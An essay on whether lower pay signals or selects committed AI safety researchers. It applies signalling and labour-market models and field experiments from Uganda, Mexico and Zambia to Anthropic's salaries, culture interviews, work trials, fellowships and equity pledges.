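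Refusing low pay can also be a misleading signal. In *Altruism and Occupational Choice*, Morduch and Szafarz (2019) model an altruist who can either work for a nonprofit at low pay or work for a company at high pay and donate part of her salary to the nonprofit. She does the most good by working for the nonprofit if she has little to spare after living costs, but earning and donating can be better if she has more. Leaving taxes aside, a researcher who takes a $1.5 million job and donates $0.5 million lives on as much as one who accepts $1 million from a mission-driven employer, yet that employer would see only that she turned its offer down. This doesn't weaken the signal from accepting low pay, but employers should be slow to conclude that people who refuse it don't care about the mission.

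### When other people reward the sacrifice

In a small field, giving up a large salary can earn a researcher respect, friends and introductions to future employers. Suppose these are worth $0.6 million a year to anyone who takes the $1 million job. An able researcher who cares nothing for the mission would then value the job at $1.6 million a year and prefer it to her outside offer of $1.5 million.

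Bénabou and Tirole describe such choices with a formula. A person who contributes an amount *a* to a good cause gets

(*v*ₐ + *v*ᵧ*y*)*a* − *C*(*a*) + reputation

where *v*ₐ is how much she cares about the cause, *v*ᵧ is how much she cares about money, *y* is the payment for each unit she contributes and *C*(*a*) is the cost to her. Her reputation improves when observers think she cares about the cause, and suffers when they think she is greedy. Observers see what she does but have to guess which motive led her to do it. If people also differ in how much they care about their image, then publicity makes the guess harder, because a good deed may be an attempt to look good. Bénabou and Tirole mention that anonymous gifts are typically under 1% of donations and that people admire them most.

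Spence answered this by counting such benefits as part of the wage. With a fixed reward of $0.6 million, the range of pay that separates the committed from the uncommitted drops from $0.9–1.5 million to $0.3–0.9 million, so the employer can restore the signal by paying less.

A second defence is that the reward can't stay fixed. People admire the sacrifice because they take it as evidence of commitment, so they should admire it less as uncommitted people start to make it. In the earlier example, five of the 20 able candidates are committed. Suppose admiration is worth $0.8 million multiplied by the share of those accepting who are committed. If only the five accepted, it would be worth the full $0.8 million and others would join them. Once three uncommitted people have joined, the share is five in eight and admiration is worth $0.5 million. The job is then worth exactly $1.5 million to an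 uncommitted person, and a fourth has no reason to join. Acceptance is still evidence of commitment, since 62.5% of those who accept are committed, compared with 25% of all able candidates.

Turning down an outside offer becomes a weaker signal as more people watch. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on it for show. When more depends on the impression they make, their behaviour reveals more about their skill at making it and less about what they would have done anyway. Showing their behaviour to new observers can therefore leave the existing ones worse informed. A safety employer might learn more from a candidate who quietly turned down a lucrative offer two years ago than from one who announced a similar refusal online, where funders, friends and future employers would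 see it.

A small field has the compensating advantage that job seekers can build a reputation for honest signalling. Spence assumed that they are numerous and enter the market too rarely to do so. In AI safety, someone who took a modest salary to impress people and left for a frontier company a year later would find it hard to impress them that way again.

### When the sacrifice is enjoyable

An able and committed researcher who takes the $1 million job gives up $0.5 million in pay and gains $0.6 million in satisfaction. She is $0.1 million better off, so it is odd to call her choice a sacrifice. The standard model easily accommodates this, because separation requires that copying her be costly for someone without her commitment, whether or not the choice is painful for her. Spence allowed for people who enjoy education by treating their enjoyment as a reduction in its cost. Enjoyment that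 comes from commitment to the mission makes the signal work better.

The signalling model fails when a researcher's enjoyment of the work doesn't come from advancing the mission. Morduch and Szafarz distinguish pure altruism, caring about what a charity achieves, from warm glow, the pleasure of one's own act of giving. A researcher who mostly feels warm glow will accept low pay as readily as one who wants AI to be safe, but she may be less willing to drop a favourite project when it turns out not to help. Warm glow might be particularly strong for people who give their labour. Morduch and Szafarz cite laboratory evidence from Brown and colleagues that people would rather give work than the equivalent amount of money.

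The research can also be enjoyable. If interesting problems and good colleagues made the $1 million job worth an extra $0.6 million to any able researcher, all 20 able candidates would accept it. The employer could again restore the signal by lowering its pay, or it could look at candidates whose other offer was for equally interesting work. Someone who turns down a well-paid research job to do similar research on safety gives better evidence of commitment than someone who turns down a bank job. An employer could also ask candidates separately how much they like research and which results they want it to produce, but they could say anything unless their answers had consequences for them.

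### When the employer pays the most

Anthropic is in roughly the position of the employer offering $1.6 million. Its staff can be as committed as anyone, but taking a job there no longer demonstrates commitment. Spence similarly argued that education may stop being a signal if it becomes so productive that everyone invests heavily in it. Bénabou and Tirole argue that any reward for a good deed raises doubts about why people do it, which would explain Amodei's worry about recent recruits.

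High pay still attracts committed candidates, but the company learns less about who is committed. All five able and committed people in the invented pool would accept $1.6 million. If the company used verified offers to hire only the able, it would employ 20 people for $32 million a year, compared with $5 million for the five who would come at $1 million. That may be a good bargain for a business that needs many skilled researchers and can find useful work for the other 15, but not for a small nonprofit whose staff must all be committed.

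Some employees of a top-paying company can still send the signal by refusing an even larger offer. If someone accepts a salary of *w* when *v* is available, the job is worth at least *v* − *w* more to them than its salary. For an Anthropic researcher on $1.6 million who turned down $5 million from Meta, that difference would be at least $3.4 million a year. However, expected gains on Anthropic's shares might account for much of it, and not every researcher had an offer from Meta to refuse.

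A committed researcher may be reluctant to ask for less than the company offers. Bénabou and Tirole find that people may avoid turning down a reward because observers would suspect them of doing it for appearances. The company can make the choice less awkward by offering a menu, as an insurer does. For example, recruits could choose between a salary of $1.6 million and a salary of $1.3 million with another $0.6 million a year for the company's safety research. Someone who values each dollar of that research at 60 cents would choose the second package, which is worth $1.66 million to her. Someone who places no value on the research would take the larger salary. The company could no longer tell the two apart if managers promoted people for choosing the second package, because ambitious recruits would then choose it whatever they thought of safety.

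A mission-driven company that pays very well also makes it harder for other employers to treat accepting low pay as a signal of commitment. Delfgaauw and Dur leave rival offers out of their model, but acknowledge that motivated workers would be less willing to accept low pay if other firms offered equally meaningful jobs. Suppose a nonprofit pays $1 million and a company offers $1.6 million for safety work that serves the same purpose. A committed researcher who values that purpose at $0.6 million gets $1.6 million in value from the nonprofit and $2.2 million from the company, while an uncommitted one gets only the salary. Both are $0.6 million better off at the company, so commitment no longer affects the choice and no able candidate accepts the nonprofit's job.

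The nonprofit can still learn something from a refusal if its mission differs from the company's. Suppose the evaluator earning $320,000 got her $450,000 offer from a frontier company's safety team. If hours, colleagues and research conditions were the same, turning it down would show that she is willing to give up at least $130,000 a year for something the company's safety work lacks, such as independence from the developer whose models she tests.

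## Whether lower pay selects more committed people

An employer that can't tell which applicants are committed might attract a more committed group by paying less. This didn't work in the invented pool of 100 candidates, because a low salary drove away the able people and kept everyone without a better offer. But that result depended on the numbers chosen for the example, and real candidates may differ less from one another. Economists have worked out when a lower salary helps, and have tested the idea by recruiting for real jobs in Uganda, Mexico and Zambia.

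### Filling the post or finding the right person

Delfgaauw and Dur model an employer with a single vacancy. It advertises a salary, which it has to honour, and each potential applicant has some chance of seeing the advertisement. All of them have the same outside offer, but they differ in how motivated they are to do this particular job. Motivated people produce more and will work for less. Applying takes time and effort, so someone who sees the advertisement applies only if

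*p*(*U* − *U*₀) ≥ *C*

where *p* is her chance of getting the job, *U* is what the job is worth to her at the advertised salary, *U*₀ is the value of her outside offer and *C* is the cost of applying.

A higher salary increases *U* for everyone, so less motivated people start to apply. The employer is then more likely to fill the post, but the average applicant is less motivated. If the employer can't tell who is motivated and picks at random, it may hire someone who applied for the extra money instead of the best applicant.

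Suppose two researchers could do a nonprofit's job, and both have outside offers of $450,000 a year. One values the mission at $150,000, so she would accept $300,000, and she would be worth $700,000 a year to the nonprofit. The other values it at $100,000, would accept $350,000, and would be worth $500,000. Each has a 50% chance of seeing the advertisement, and applying takes almost no effort.

| Salary | Chance of filling the post | Expected gain if commitment is hidden | Expected gain if commitment is visible |
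|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $350,000 | 75% | $187,500 | $212,500 |

The gain from a hire is what the researcher is worth minus her salary, and the table shows this gain multiplied by the chance of hiring her. The nonprofit does better with the lower salary if it can't tell the two researchers apart. If it can tell which one is more committed, it should pay more, because it will hire the less committed researcher only when the other hasn't applied.

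The best salary therefore depends on how costly an empty post is. If the employer could not see how committed applicants were, the higher salary would break even if the second researcher were worth about $533,000. If each researcher had a 90% chance of seeing the advertisement, the post would rarely stay empty, so the lower salary would be better even if the employer could see commitment. Low pay suits an employer who has plenty of suitable applicants and no good way to judge their motives.

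The employer should not necessarily pay as little as possible. Delfgaauw and Dur argue that a salary only the most motivated person in the economy would accept will usually leave the post empty, because that person may never see the advertisement. They are objecting to an earlier model by Handy and Katz (1998), which implied that a very low salary would guarantee a motivated worker.

Delfgaauw and Dur also find that an employer should fix the salary before it asks about motivation. Suppose it advertises no salary and plans to offer each candidate the least it thinks she would accept. The least motivated person who might apply can't expect an offer good enough to justify the effort of applying, so she stays away. The next least motivated person is then in the same position, and in the end nobody applies. Even if applying took no effort, a committed candidate would have a reason to hide her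 commitment, since revealing it would lower her pay. A fixed salary removes that reason. Anthropic's refusal to negotiate may have this advantage, since a recruit loses nothing by admitting that she would have come for less.

### When a company bids for the same people

Able AI researchers have much better outside offers than less able ones, but Delfgaauw and Dur's model leaves this out. *Competition for Talent when Firms' Mission Matters* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2019) models a nonprofit and a company competing for workers who differ in both ability and motivation. Able workers find effort less burdensome. Motivated workers get some satisfaction from belonging to the nonprofit, however hard they work there, and none from belonging to the company. The employers can see neither trait, so each offers workers a choice of packages that combine a workload with a salary.

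A worker who is indifferent between the two jobs must get the same total value from each. That gives

company pay − nonprofit pay = *m* + ½*θ*(*x*² − *y*²)

where *m* is the dollar value she places on the nonprofit's mission, *θ* measures how costly effort is to her, and *x* and *y* are the effort that the company and the nonprofit require. The first term is her labour donation, which always makes the company's pay higher. The second is compensation for the harder job, and it can be positive or negative.

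Suppose the indifferent researcher values the mission at $100,000. She would need $200,000 to compensate her for the effort of the company's workload and $150,000 for the nonprofit's. The company then has to pay $150,000 more than the nonprofit, of which only $100,000 is a labour donation. If she needed $350,000 for the nonprofit's workload instead, the second term would be minus $150,000, and the nonprofit would pay $50,000 more than the company even though she would still be donating $100,000.

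In Barigozzi and Burani's model, the employer that earns more from each unit of effort asks for more effort and attracts a larger share of the able workers than of the less able. If the company has this advantage, the nonprofit always pays less. If the nonprofit has a small advantage, it still pays less, because the labour donation lowers pay by more than the extra work raises it. With a moderate advantage, the nonprofit pays only its able workers more than the company would, and with a large one it pays all its workers more.

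Barigozzi and Burani say that the nonprofit in their model could equally be a business that gives up some revenue for a social purpose. Anthropic fits that description reasonably well. It earns so much per employee that it could pay more than its rivals and still receive a labour donation from its staff. The fit is imperfect because some of its rivals also employ safety researchers, who may care about the work wherever they do it.

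The model's predictions are less encouraging for a small nonprofit. If the nonprofit's disadvantage is large compared with the differences in ability among workers, it has to make the package for able workers very demanding to deter less able applicants from choosing it. Few able people then want the job, and there can be almost none. Those who take it are highly motivated and give up a lot of pay.

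### What the nonprofit pay gap measures

Economists who compare pay in nonprofits and companies have found gaps in both directions. Barigozzi and Burani cite evidence that nonprofits pay less in American hospitals, but more in child care and nursing homes. They also cite studies in which the gap is almost absent in the lowest-level jobs and grows with seniority.

A gap in average pay is a poor measure of what people give up. Public defenders, for instance, include some who could not earn an average lawyer's pay elsewhere and some who could earn far more. Barigozzi and Burani cite studies, including work on lawyers, that attribute such gaps partly to differences in ability.

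The same problem would affect any comparison of AI salaries. Suppose researchers at a company earn $1.5 million on average and those at a nonprofit earn $1 million, but the nonprofit's researchers could have earned only $1.2 million on average at the company. Their average labour donation is $200,000, and the other $300,000 of the gap exists because the company would pay them less than its own researchers. If they could have earned $1.8 million, the donation would be $800,000, which is more than the whole gap.

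Comparing the same people's pay before and after they change jobs would remove much of the difference in ability. But researchers who move from a nonprofit to a company are likely to have unusually good offers or fading commitment, so their raises would overstate how much pay their former colleagues are giving up. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly vary the salary each person sees.

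### Uganda

BRAC, a large development charity, recruits women in rural Uganda as part-time community health promoters. They visit households, give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. These tasks are unpaid, but the promoters earn a small profit selling soap, medicines and other goods. The job takes about fifteen hours a week, and earnings vary widely.

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2016) used this variation to advertise the same job in three ways. Some leaflets listed promoters' monthly earnings as "up to 200 thousand" shillings (about $59), others as the average of 30,000 shillings ($9), and the rest as "at least 7 thousand" ($2). All three statements were true, and actual earnings did not depend on the leaflet.

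A first experiment asked 6,845 women what they thought of the job, and a second invited 4,863 women in 315 communities to apply for it. *Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that higher advertised earnings brought in 36% more applicants. They also changed how women saw the job. *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that 40.3% of the comparison group thought making money took priority over improving health. The share was 6.9 percentage points higher among women who saw the high-pay leaflet. Advertising high pay made women who had volunteered in health care before less likely to apply and other women more likely to.

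The women BRAC appointed differed in the same way. Deserranno gave them the chance to donate privately to a health charity. She reports in the World Economic Forum's *Why higher pay may put off the best candidates* that recruits from the high-pay and medium-pay villages were less likely to give a large amount and more likely to give nothing.

Over the next two years, 27% of the promoters dropped out. Those from high-pay villages were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit than those from low-pay villages, according to J-PAL. The low-pay recruits also worked harder, visiting more households and carrying out more checks on mothers and babies. People in their areas were more likely to know how to treat diarrhoea.

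Disappointment could explain some of the extra quitting. A woman whose leaflet mentioned 200,000 shillings but who earned 30,000 might leave however much she cared about health. But the medium-pay leaflet gave the true average, and the women who responded to it also performed worse than the low-pay group, so disappointment probably isn't the whole explanation. Commitment did predict who stayed. A woman who gave one standard deviation more to the charity was 8 percentage points less likely to drop out, and one with experience as a health volunteer was 11 points less likely.

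### Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Their job was to find out which public services were failing and work with local authorities to improve them. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi arranged for 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos, then about $500, while another 41 advertised 3,750 pesos. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and attitudes to public service.

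The higher wage attracted more capable applicants, who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of motivation for public service. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) conclude in *Strengthening State Capabilities* that higher pay did not attract less motivated applicants.

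The higher wage also raised the share of job offers accepted by 15.1 percentage points, from 42.9% at the lower wage. At the lower wage, each extra ten kilometres between home and work reduced acceptance by 2.7 points, but at the higher wage distance made almost no difference.

The evidence on motivation is weaker than the evidence on ability. Applicants can claim to care about social justice more easily than they can fake a high score on an intelligence test, and they have more reason to make that claim when the job pays better. Deserranno's measure is harder to fake because her recruits had to give up real money to look generous. The Mexican study also stopped at recruitment, so we don't know whether the better-paid agents did better work or stayed longer.

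### Zambia

When the government of Zambia created the post of community health assistant, it let researchers vary how districts advertised it. Some districts stressed career prospects and others stressed service to the community. In *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016) explain how they separated the effect on who applied from the effect on how hard people worked. Once hired, all the assistants had the same career prospects, whichever advertisement they had seen, so a difference in their performance should come from the kind of person each advertisement attracted.

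The recruits from career-focused districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, more women gave birth in health facilities and breastfeeding increased. People interested in their own advancement evidently did more for their communities than those who had responded to an appeal to serve.

The Zambia experiment tested the effect of offering career prospects, not higher salaries. People who want promotion have a reason to work hard for years, while people attracted by a high fixed salary have it as soon as they are hired. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ambition is compatible with good work than that high pay does no harm.

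### Why the results differ

The Ugandan women were choosing a part-time job with an employer that was new to their villages. They had little other information, so they used the advertised earnings to judge what the job involved. The Mexican applicants knew what a government job was. The two wages in Mexico also differed by only a third, while the highest earnings figure advertised in Uganda was nearly 29 times the lowest. Both Mexican wages were close to the 4,276 pesos that applicants had earned on average in their last job.

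The skill the jobs required probably mattered too. Health promoters in Uganda mostly had farms or small businesses of their own, and nothing suggests that the most capable among them had far better offers. This resembles Delfgaauw and Dur's model, in which candidates differ mainly in motivation and higher pay attracts less motivated people. In Mexico, the higher wage attracted people who could earn more elsewhere, as we would expect when more capable candidates have better outside offers.

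In the same labour market, a higher salary can attract both people who care less and people who are more able, and the result for the employer depends on whom it hires. BRAC chose from two or three applicants per post, so a change in the applicant pool soon affected whom it hired. The Mexican government had more than six applicants per post and excluded those with low test scores.

The case for low pay also depends on whether committed people work harder. Delfgaauw and Dur assume that they do, while Barigozzi and Burani assume that they merely accept less pay. Barigozzi and Burani cite a laboratory experiment by Fehrler and Kosfeld (2014) in which people worked no harder when their effort also earned money for a charity of their choice. In a similar experiment by Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2010), in which students entered data, only women increased their effort, and only slightly. If commitment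 has little effect on effort, an employer gains less from using low pay to select committed people, although they may still stay longer.

In another laboratory study covered in Barigozzi and Burani's review, Banuri and Keefer (2016) found a weak positive correlation between talent and commitment among Indonesian university students, but it was not statistically significant. On that evidence, talented people are no less likely than others to be committed. They are harder to recruit at low pay because they have other offers.

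### How far the evidence applies to AI researchers

The two Mexican wages differed by $125 a month, while a safety researcher at a nonprofit may have an outside offer that pays an extra $500,000 a year. No field experiment has offered people amounts like that. A few years at a frontier company could pay off a mortgage and fund an early retirement, which could persuade even people who care a great deal about the nonprofit's work. A large offer might therefore separate committed people from uncommitted ones less well than a small offer does.

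The information effect in Uganda should be weaker for experienced researchers. They have read an employer's papers and know people who work there, so they don't need to infer what the job is like from the salary. A student who has only read the advertisement may be more like the women in BRAC's villages. If a safety nonprofit started advertising salaries of $900,000, she might suspect that it had become a business.

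None of the three experiments included a rival that returned later with a better offer. As far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to poach the Ugandan promoters during the two years over which they quit. A later offer is the main danger for a mission-driven AI employer, and people who stay in a badly paid job when they have few alternatives might leave when they have many.

A health worker's output is also easier to measure than a safety researcher's. Deserranno could record household visits and ask families about diarrhoea. A safety researcher who cares only about her reputation might publish as many papers as a colleague who cares about the risks, but choose less useful questions. This makes commitment more valuable to a safety employer, but the employer may never find out whether paying less has helped.

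### The argument over salaries in AI safety

People in AI safety and effective altruism disagree about nonprofit salaries along the same lines. Those who favour modest pay argue that generous pay attracts applicants who don't share the nonprofit's aim. If it hires them, its research may drift towards whatever impresses future employers. The problem can spread because early employees interview later ones. Donors' money is also limited. A $3 million budget pays for 15 researchers at $200,000 or ten at $300,000, so the higher salary is worth paying only if the ten do more useful work than the 15 would.

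The Ugandan results are the best evidence that lower pay selects more committed people, particularly because the low-pay recruits stayed longer and did more of the unpaid work. These findings apply most directly to junior posts, where safety organisations have many applicants and can expect to fill the job whatever it pays.

Those who favour higher pay reply that low salaries exclude able people and people with families. Two researchers might be equally worried about AI and equally good at the work, but one is single and can live on $100,000 a year, while the other has two children and an expensive mortgage and needs $200,000. A nonprofit that pays $150,000 can hire only the first. It has selected for low living costs, though it may conclude that she is more committed. Low pay also favours people with a well-paid partner.

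The Mexican experiment supports this reply. The higher wage attracted people with better alternatives and made distance from home matter far less to them, with no sign that they cared less about public service. Higher pay may likewise make a researcher more willing to move her family to London or San Francisco, even if it doesn't match a frontier company's offer. In the example, another $50,000 would let the parent afford to work at the nonprofit, while someone who cared only about money would still prefer the company.

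The case for low pay is weakest for experienced researchers. Few people can do their jobs, so a vacancy may last for months. These researchers are also more likely to have children and good outside offers. Their past choices make their commitment easier to judge, so employers have less need to use low pay to deter less committed applicants. For this reason, Delfgaauw and Dur predict that pay will rise more steeply with experience in jobs where motivation matters.

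### Amodei's reported worry

On 3 August 2026, Axios first reported that Amodei worries about recruits who come for the money, citing one unnamed source in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Axios repeated this three weeks later in a story about Anthropic's job interviews, and Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* noted that Anthropic had not commented publicly on it. Fortune (2026) described it as a worry about keeping genuinely committed employees, and mentioned it alongside base salaries of more than $400,000.

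After Anthropic's stock-market listing made hundreds of people millionaires, Amodei was asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," he said, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). This might put pressure on rivals, but it reveals little about the recruits, who have already accepted the job and lose nothing by giving a flattering reason.

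People online ridiculed the August report. One widely shared reply read, "Breaking: people work for money." Gergely Orosz, an engineer, argued more seriously that the head of the company reported to pay the most had little reason to complain that people came for the pay. The Next Web, which collected the replies, also quoted a developer who said that nobody can really test conviction while pay is so high.

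Orosz is right about the cause, but Amodei can think the salaries are worth paying and still regret the motives of some people they attract. In Delfgaauw and Dur's model, an employer that loses a lot from every empty post should pay more and accept a less motivated pool of applicants. Given Anthropic's revenue per employee, empty posts would be very expensive.

An interest in money does not show that a recruit lacks commitment. Some researchers told Axios that they expected their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems did more of the work of building new models. Someone who believes that has good reason to earn as much as she can now, even if she also joined to make AI safer. Her motives would be easier to judge if Anthropic's shares fell sharply and a rival offered her more.

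## What employers can observe: interviews, trials, pledges and forgone pay

An employer has to judge a researcher's commitment from an interview, a sample of her work, and what she has already given up or pledged to give away. This evidence helps only if uncommitted people would find it harder to produce, and an employer can easily mistake talent, wealth or spare time for commitment.

### The culture interview

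Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant told Axios about being asked to imagine that Anthropic had given up its plans for AI on safety grounds, leaving employees with worthless shares, and to say how they would react. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions without fully scripting them, so both accounts could be right. Interviewers also ask candidates about a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it.

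Accounts conflict on when Anthropic began asking the share-price question. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) presented it as something the company was now asking. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, but posts on Blind suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a video about two years ago that the company had held culture interviews "since day one". The most likely explanation is that the culture interview predates the question and some interviewers never ask it.

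An answer to the question is weak evidence of commitment, because a candidate who would resign the day after the shares collapsed can still say she would be proud of the company. She can also guess which answer the interviewer wants, since the word "mission" appears six times on the careers page that describes the interviews. The applicant on Blind who admitted they would be unhappy thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

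Suppose Anthropic interviews the 20 able candidates from the invented pool, five of whom are committed, and rejects anyone who admits that they would mind losing the money. If five of the 15 uncommitted candidates admit it, the committed share of those remaining rises from a quarter to a third. If only one admits it, the share barely rises, to five in 19, or 26%. If two committed candidates also say truthfully that they would be upset, though they would support the decision, rejecting them leaves three committed people out of 17, or 18%, which is lower than if the company had never asked.

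Some candidates pay for coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies, and Fore reports fees of more than $4,000. Aline Lerner, who founded the preparation company Interviewing.io, said that a few thousand dollars might buy a salary increase of $200,000. At that figure, a $4,000 course pays for itself within a year, on average, if it raises the chance of getting the job by two percentage points. Most of this practice is probably technical, but a coach could also help a candidate rehearse an answer about worthless shares. Paying the fee doesn't show commitment, because the job is worth far more than $4,000 even to an uncommitted candidate.

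### When a free answer is informative

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make, can be informative if the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. The more their interests differ, the less the listener can learn.

A company could therefore learn more from the culture interview if it used the answers to place people rather than reject them. Suppose it has safety jobs and commercial jobs, all paying $1.6 million, and an uncommitted researcher slightly prefers commercial work. If she will get a job whatever she answers, she has no reason to pretend she cares about safety. If admitting her indifference means rejection, and her outside offer is $1.5 million, she gains $100,000 a year by lying. Anthropic gives all its candidates the interview, so most presumably treat it as a test they have to pass.

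An answer to the question about a moral quandary is somewhat better evidence, because it concerns something the candidate did. If she says that she delayed a product launch over a safety problem, a former colleague may be able to confirm it. But she can still choose her most flattering story, and a candidate who has never held a job with much responsibility may not have a good one.

Asking the share-price question might also serve as a warning that the company may put safety ahead of the value of employees' shares. Recruits who have heard it would find it hard to claim later that they weren't told. Some candidates who dislike the idea may withdraw, but probably not many, because current salaries are high.

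### Work trials

In a work trial, a candidate does a sample of the job and the employer assesses the result. This gives much better evidence of ability than a CV, as an attempt to find safety researchers inside IT consultancies illustrates. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 1,100 of the nearly 3.3 million employees at 403 consultancies were capable of technical machine-learning research. Their automated CV filter caught 79% of qualified people and wrongly passed about 7% of the others. Because so few employees were qualified, one picked at random from those who passed the filter would have only about one chance in 270 of being qualified.

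Schons and colleagues also approached 97 firms about a two-month engagement that would begin with a three-day trial. Of these, 57 came from outside their list of machine-learning consultancies. They made contact with 47 of the 97 and received 20 applications. Twelve of the applicants dropped out or failed at the application stage, and the other eight took the trial in July and August 2025.

The task involved unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge, such as how to build a weapon, from a trained model. Each firm had to extend an existing unlearning method to remove the knowledge in several rounds, then connect the new method to the researchers' evaluation code. The firms sent daily progress updates and submitted their code with a written report. Three firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation for technical safety work, two earned a conditional recommendation, and three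 earned none.

Five successes out of eight is a high rate, but those eight firms had already passed several rounds of selection. The five were about 5% of the firms that Schons and colleagues approached. Some of the others may have been able to do the work, since small firms tended to say they were too busy and large ones wanted bigger contracts.

The trial tested ability and gave little evidence of commitment. The firms charged between $45 and $350 an hour. Two did the trial for free, but a business may do three days' unpaid work to win a two-month contract. The highly competent consultancies could carry out a safety project, but even they preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the research should achieve. A three-day task with a fixed goal doesn't test which project a researcher would choose or whether she would abandon it if it stopped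 being useful, and an employer that wants committed people often cares more about those things.

Candidates can also get help from AI systems. Schons and colleagues gave the same task to agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The agents scored between 30% and 40%, and none of their 16 attempts earned a recommendation. Those models are now more than a year old. By September 2026, Claude models were writing 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to prospectus figures reported in Mint. To find out what a candidate understands, an employer would have to watch her work or question her about it afterwards.

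A longer trial could reveal more about motives. Over two months, a manager may see whether a researcher reports a result that spoils her own paper, or does dull checking that nobody will praise. An uncommitted person can imitate this behaviour while the job is at stake, but it becomes more tiresome over time. However, somebody who already has a good job can take three days off much more easily than two months.

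### Research fellowships

A research fellowship is in effect a months-long trial. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has supported several hundred people since 2021. Applicants compete to work with particular mentors, who often set their own test questions. Those who get in spend about three months on a research project, and some receive funding to continue it. The Anthropic Fellows Program has a similar design. Anthropic researchers mentor the fellows, who are not guaranteed a job at the end.

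The pay a fellow gives up can be a strong signal of commitment. In the invented pool, able people could earn $1.5 million a year elsewhere and less able people $0.2 million, and committed people value the mission at $0.6 million a year. Suppose a three-month fellowship pays a $50,000 stipend and can lead to a job paying $1.6 million a year. Half of the able fellows would get the job, but only one in 20 of the less able fellows would. The table includes one year of the job's benefits.

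| Candidate | Pay lost, less stipend | Value of the mission during the fellowship | Expected gain from the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, committed | −$325,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 | $175,000 |
| Able, uncommitted | −$325,000 | $0 | $50,000 | −$275,000 |
| Less able, committed | $0 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Less able, uncommitted | $0 | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Among able people, only the committed apply. An able person who didn't care about the mission would have to expect to stay in the job for six and a half years to make the fellowship worthwhile. The employer can pay $1.6 million and still discourage able people who would come only for the money. It couldn't do this through salary alone. All 80 of the less able people also apply, but mentors can reject most of them at the start and assess the rest on three months of research.

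Forgone pay is good evidence of commitment only if able applicants have a lot of pay to lose. A talented doctoral student who takes a fellowship might give up a few thousand dollars and get a well-known mentor, a published paper and skills that any frontier company would pay for. She would want the place even if she planned to spend her career making models more capable. Most fellowships are designed for people at this stage. Winning a place is therefore weak evidence of commitment, although it is good evidence of ability because competition is so fierce.

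A high placement rate is not much better. A beginner who wants a well-paid research job will accept one in safety, and a programme that counts placements on the first day would miss departures six months later. The most useful product of a fellowship may be the mentor's opinion, since few others will have seen how the fellow responds to a failed experiment.

### Pledges of equity

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. If they keep the pledge, they will still have about $4 billion each on average. According to Mint, the pledges are non-binding, and the founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares each in the listing.

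The founders would give up money, but not control, by keeping the pledge. They share a special class of stock that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mint reports that each founder can sell or give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing before losing their say in how that class votes.

It is hard to say how great a sacrifice this would be. If we value money by its logarithm, as we did for the researcher who had $20 million in savings, giving away 80% of a fortune is a loss of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 at any level of wealth. That is about four times the loss to the researcher with no savings who took $1 million instead of $1.5 million. The measure probably exaggerates the loss to a billionaire, who would struggle to spend the money on herself. Until the founders transfer the shares, they risk only the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. Benjamin Soskis, a historian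 of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Anthropic employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice, and the company adds shares of its own. About half of its staff take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge and one for each that newer staff pledge, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach about $53 billion.

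Matching increases the amount that reaches charity, but it makes each pledge weaker evidence of generosity. Suppose an employee values a dollar received by her chosen charity at *a* dollars in her own pocket. If the company adds *k* dollars for each one she gives, she gains by giving whenever

*a*(1 + *k*) > 1

Without matching, an employee would give only if she valued a dollar for the charity more than a dollar of her own. One-for-one matching lowers the value she must place on the charity's dollar to 50 cents, and three-for-one matching to 25 cents. Tax relief on gifts lowers it further. A pledge from a long-serving employee therefore shows less generosity than a pledge of the same share of wealth from a recent recruit.

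Staff can also give to causes other than AI safety, such as global health or animal welfare. Someone who wants to pay for as many malaria nets as possible has a good reason to accept a higher salary from a rival. Her pledge shows that she is altruistic, but she may be easier to hire away than a selfish colleague who enjoys the work. The matching scheme reduces this risk, because a rival without one would have to pay her much more before she could fund the same number of nets.

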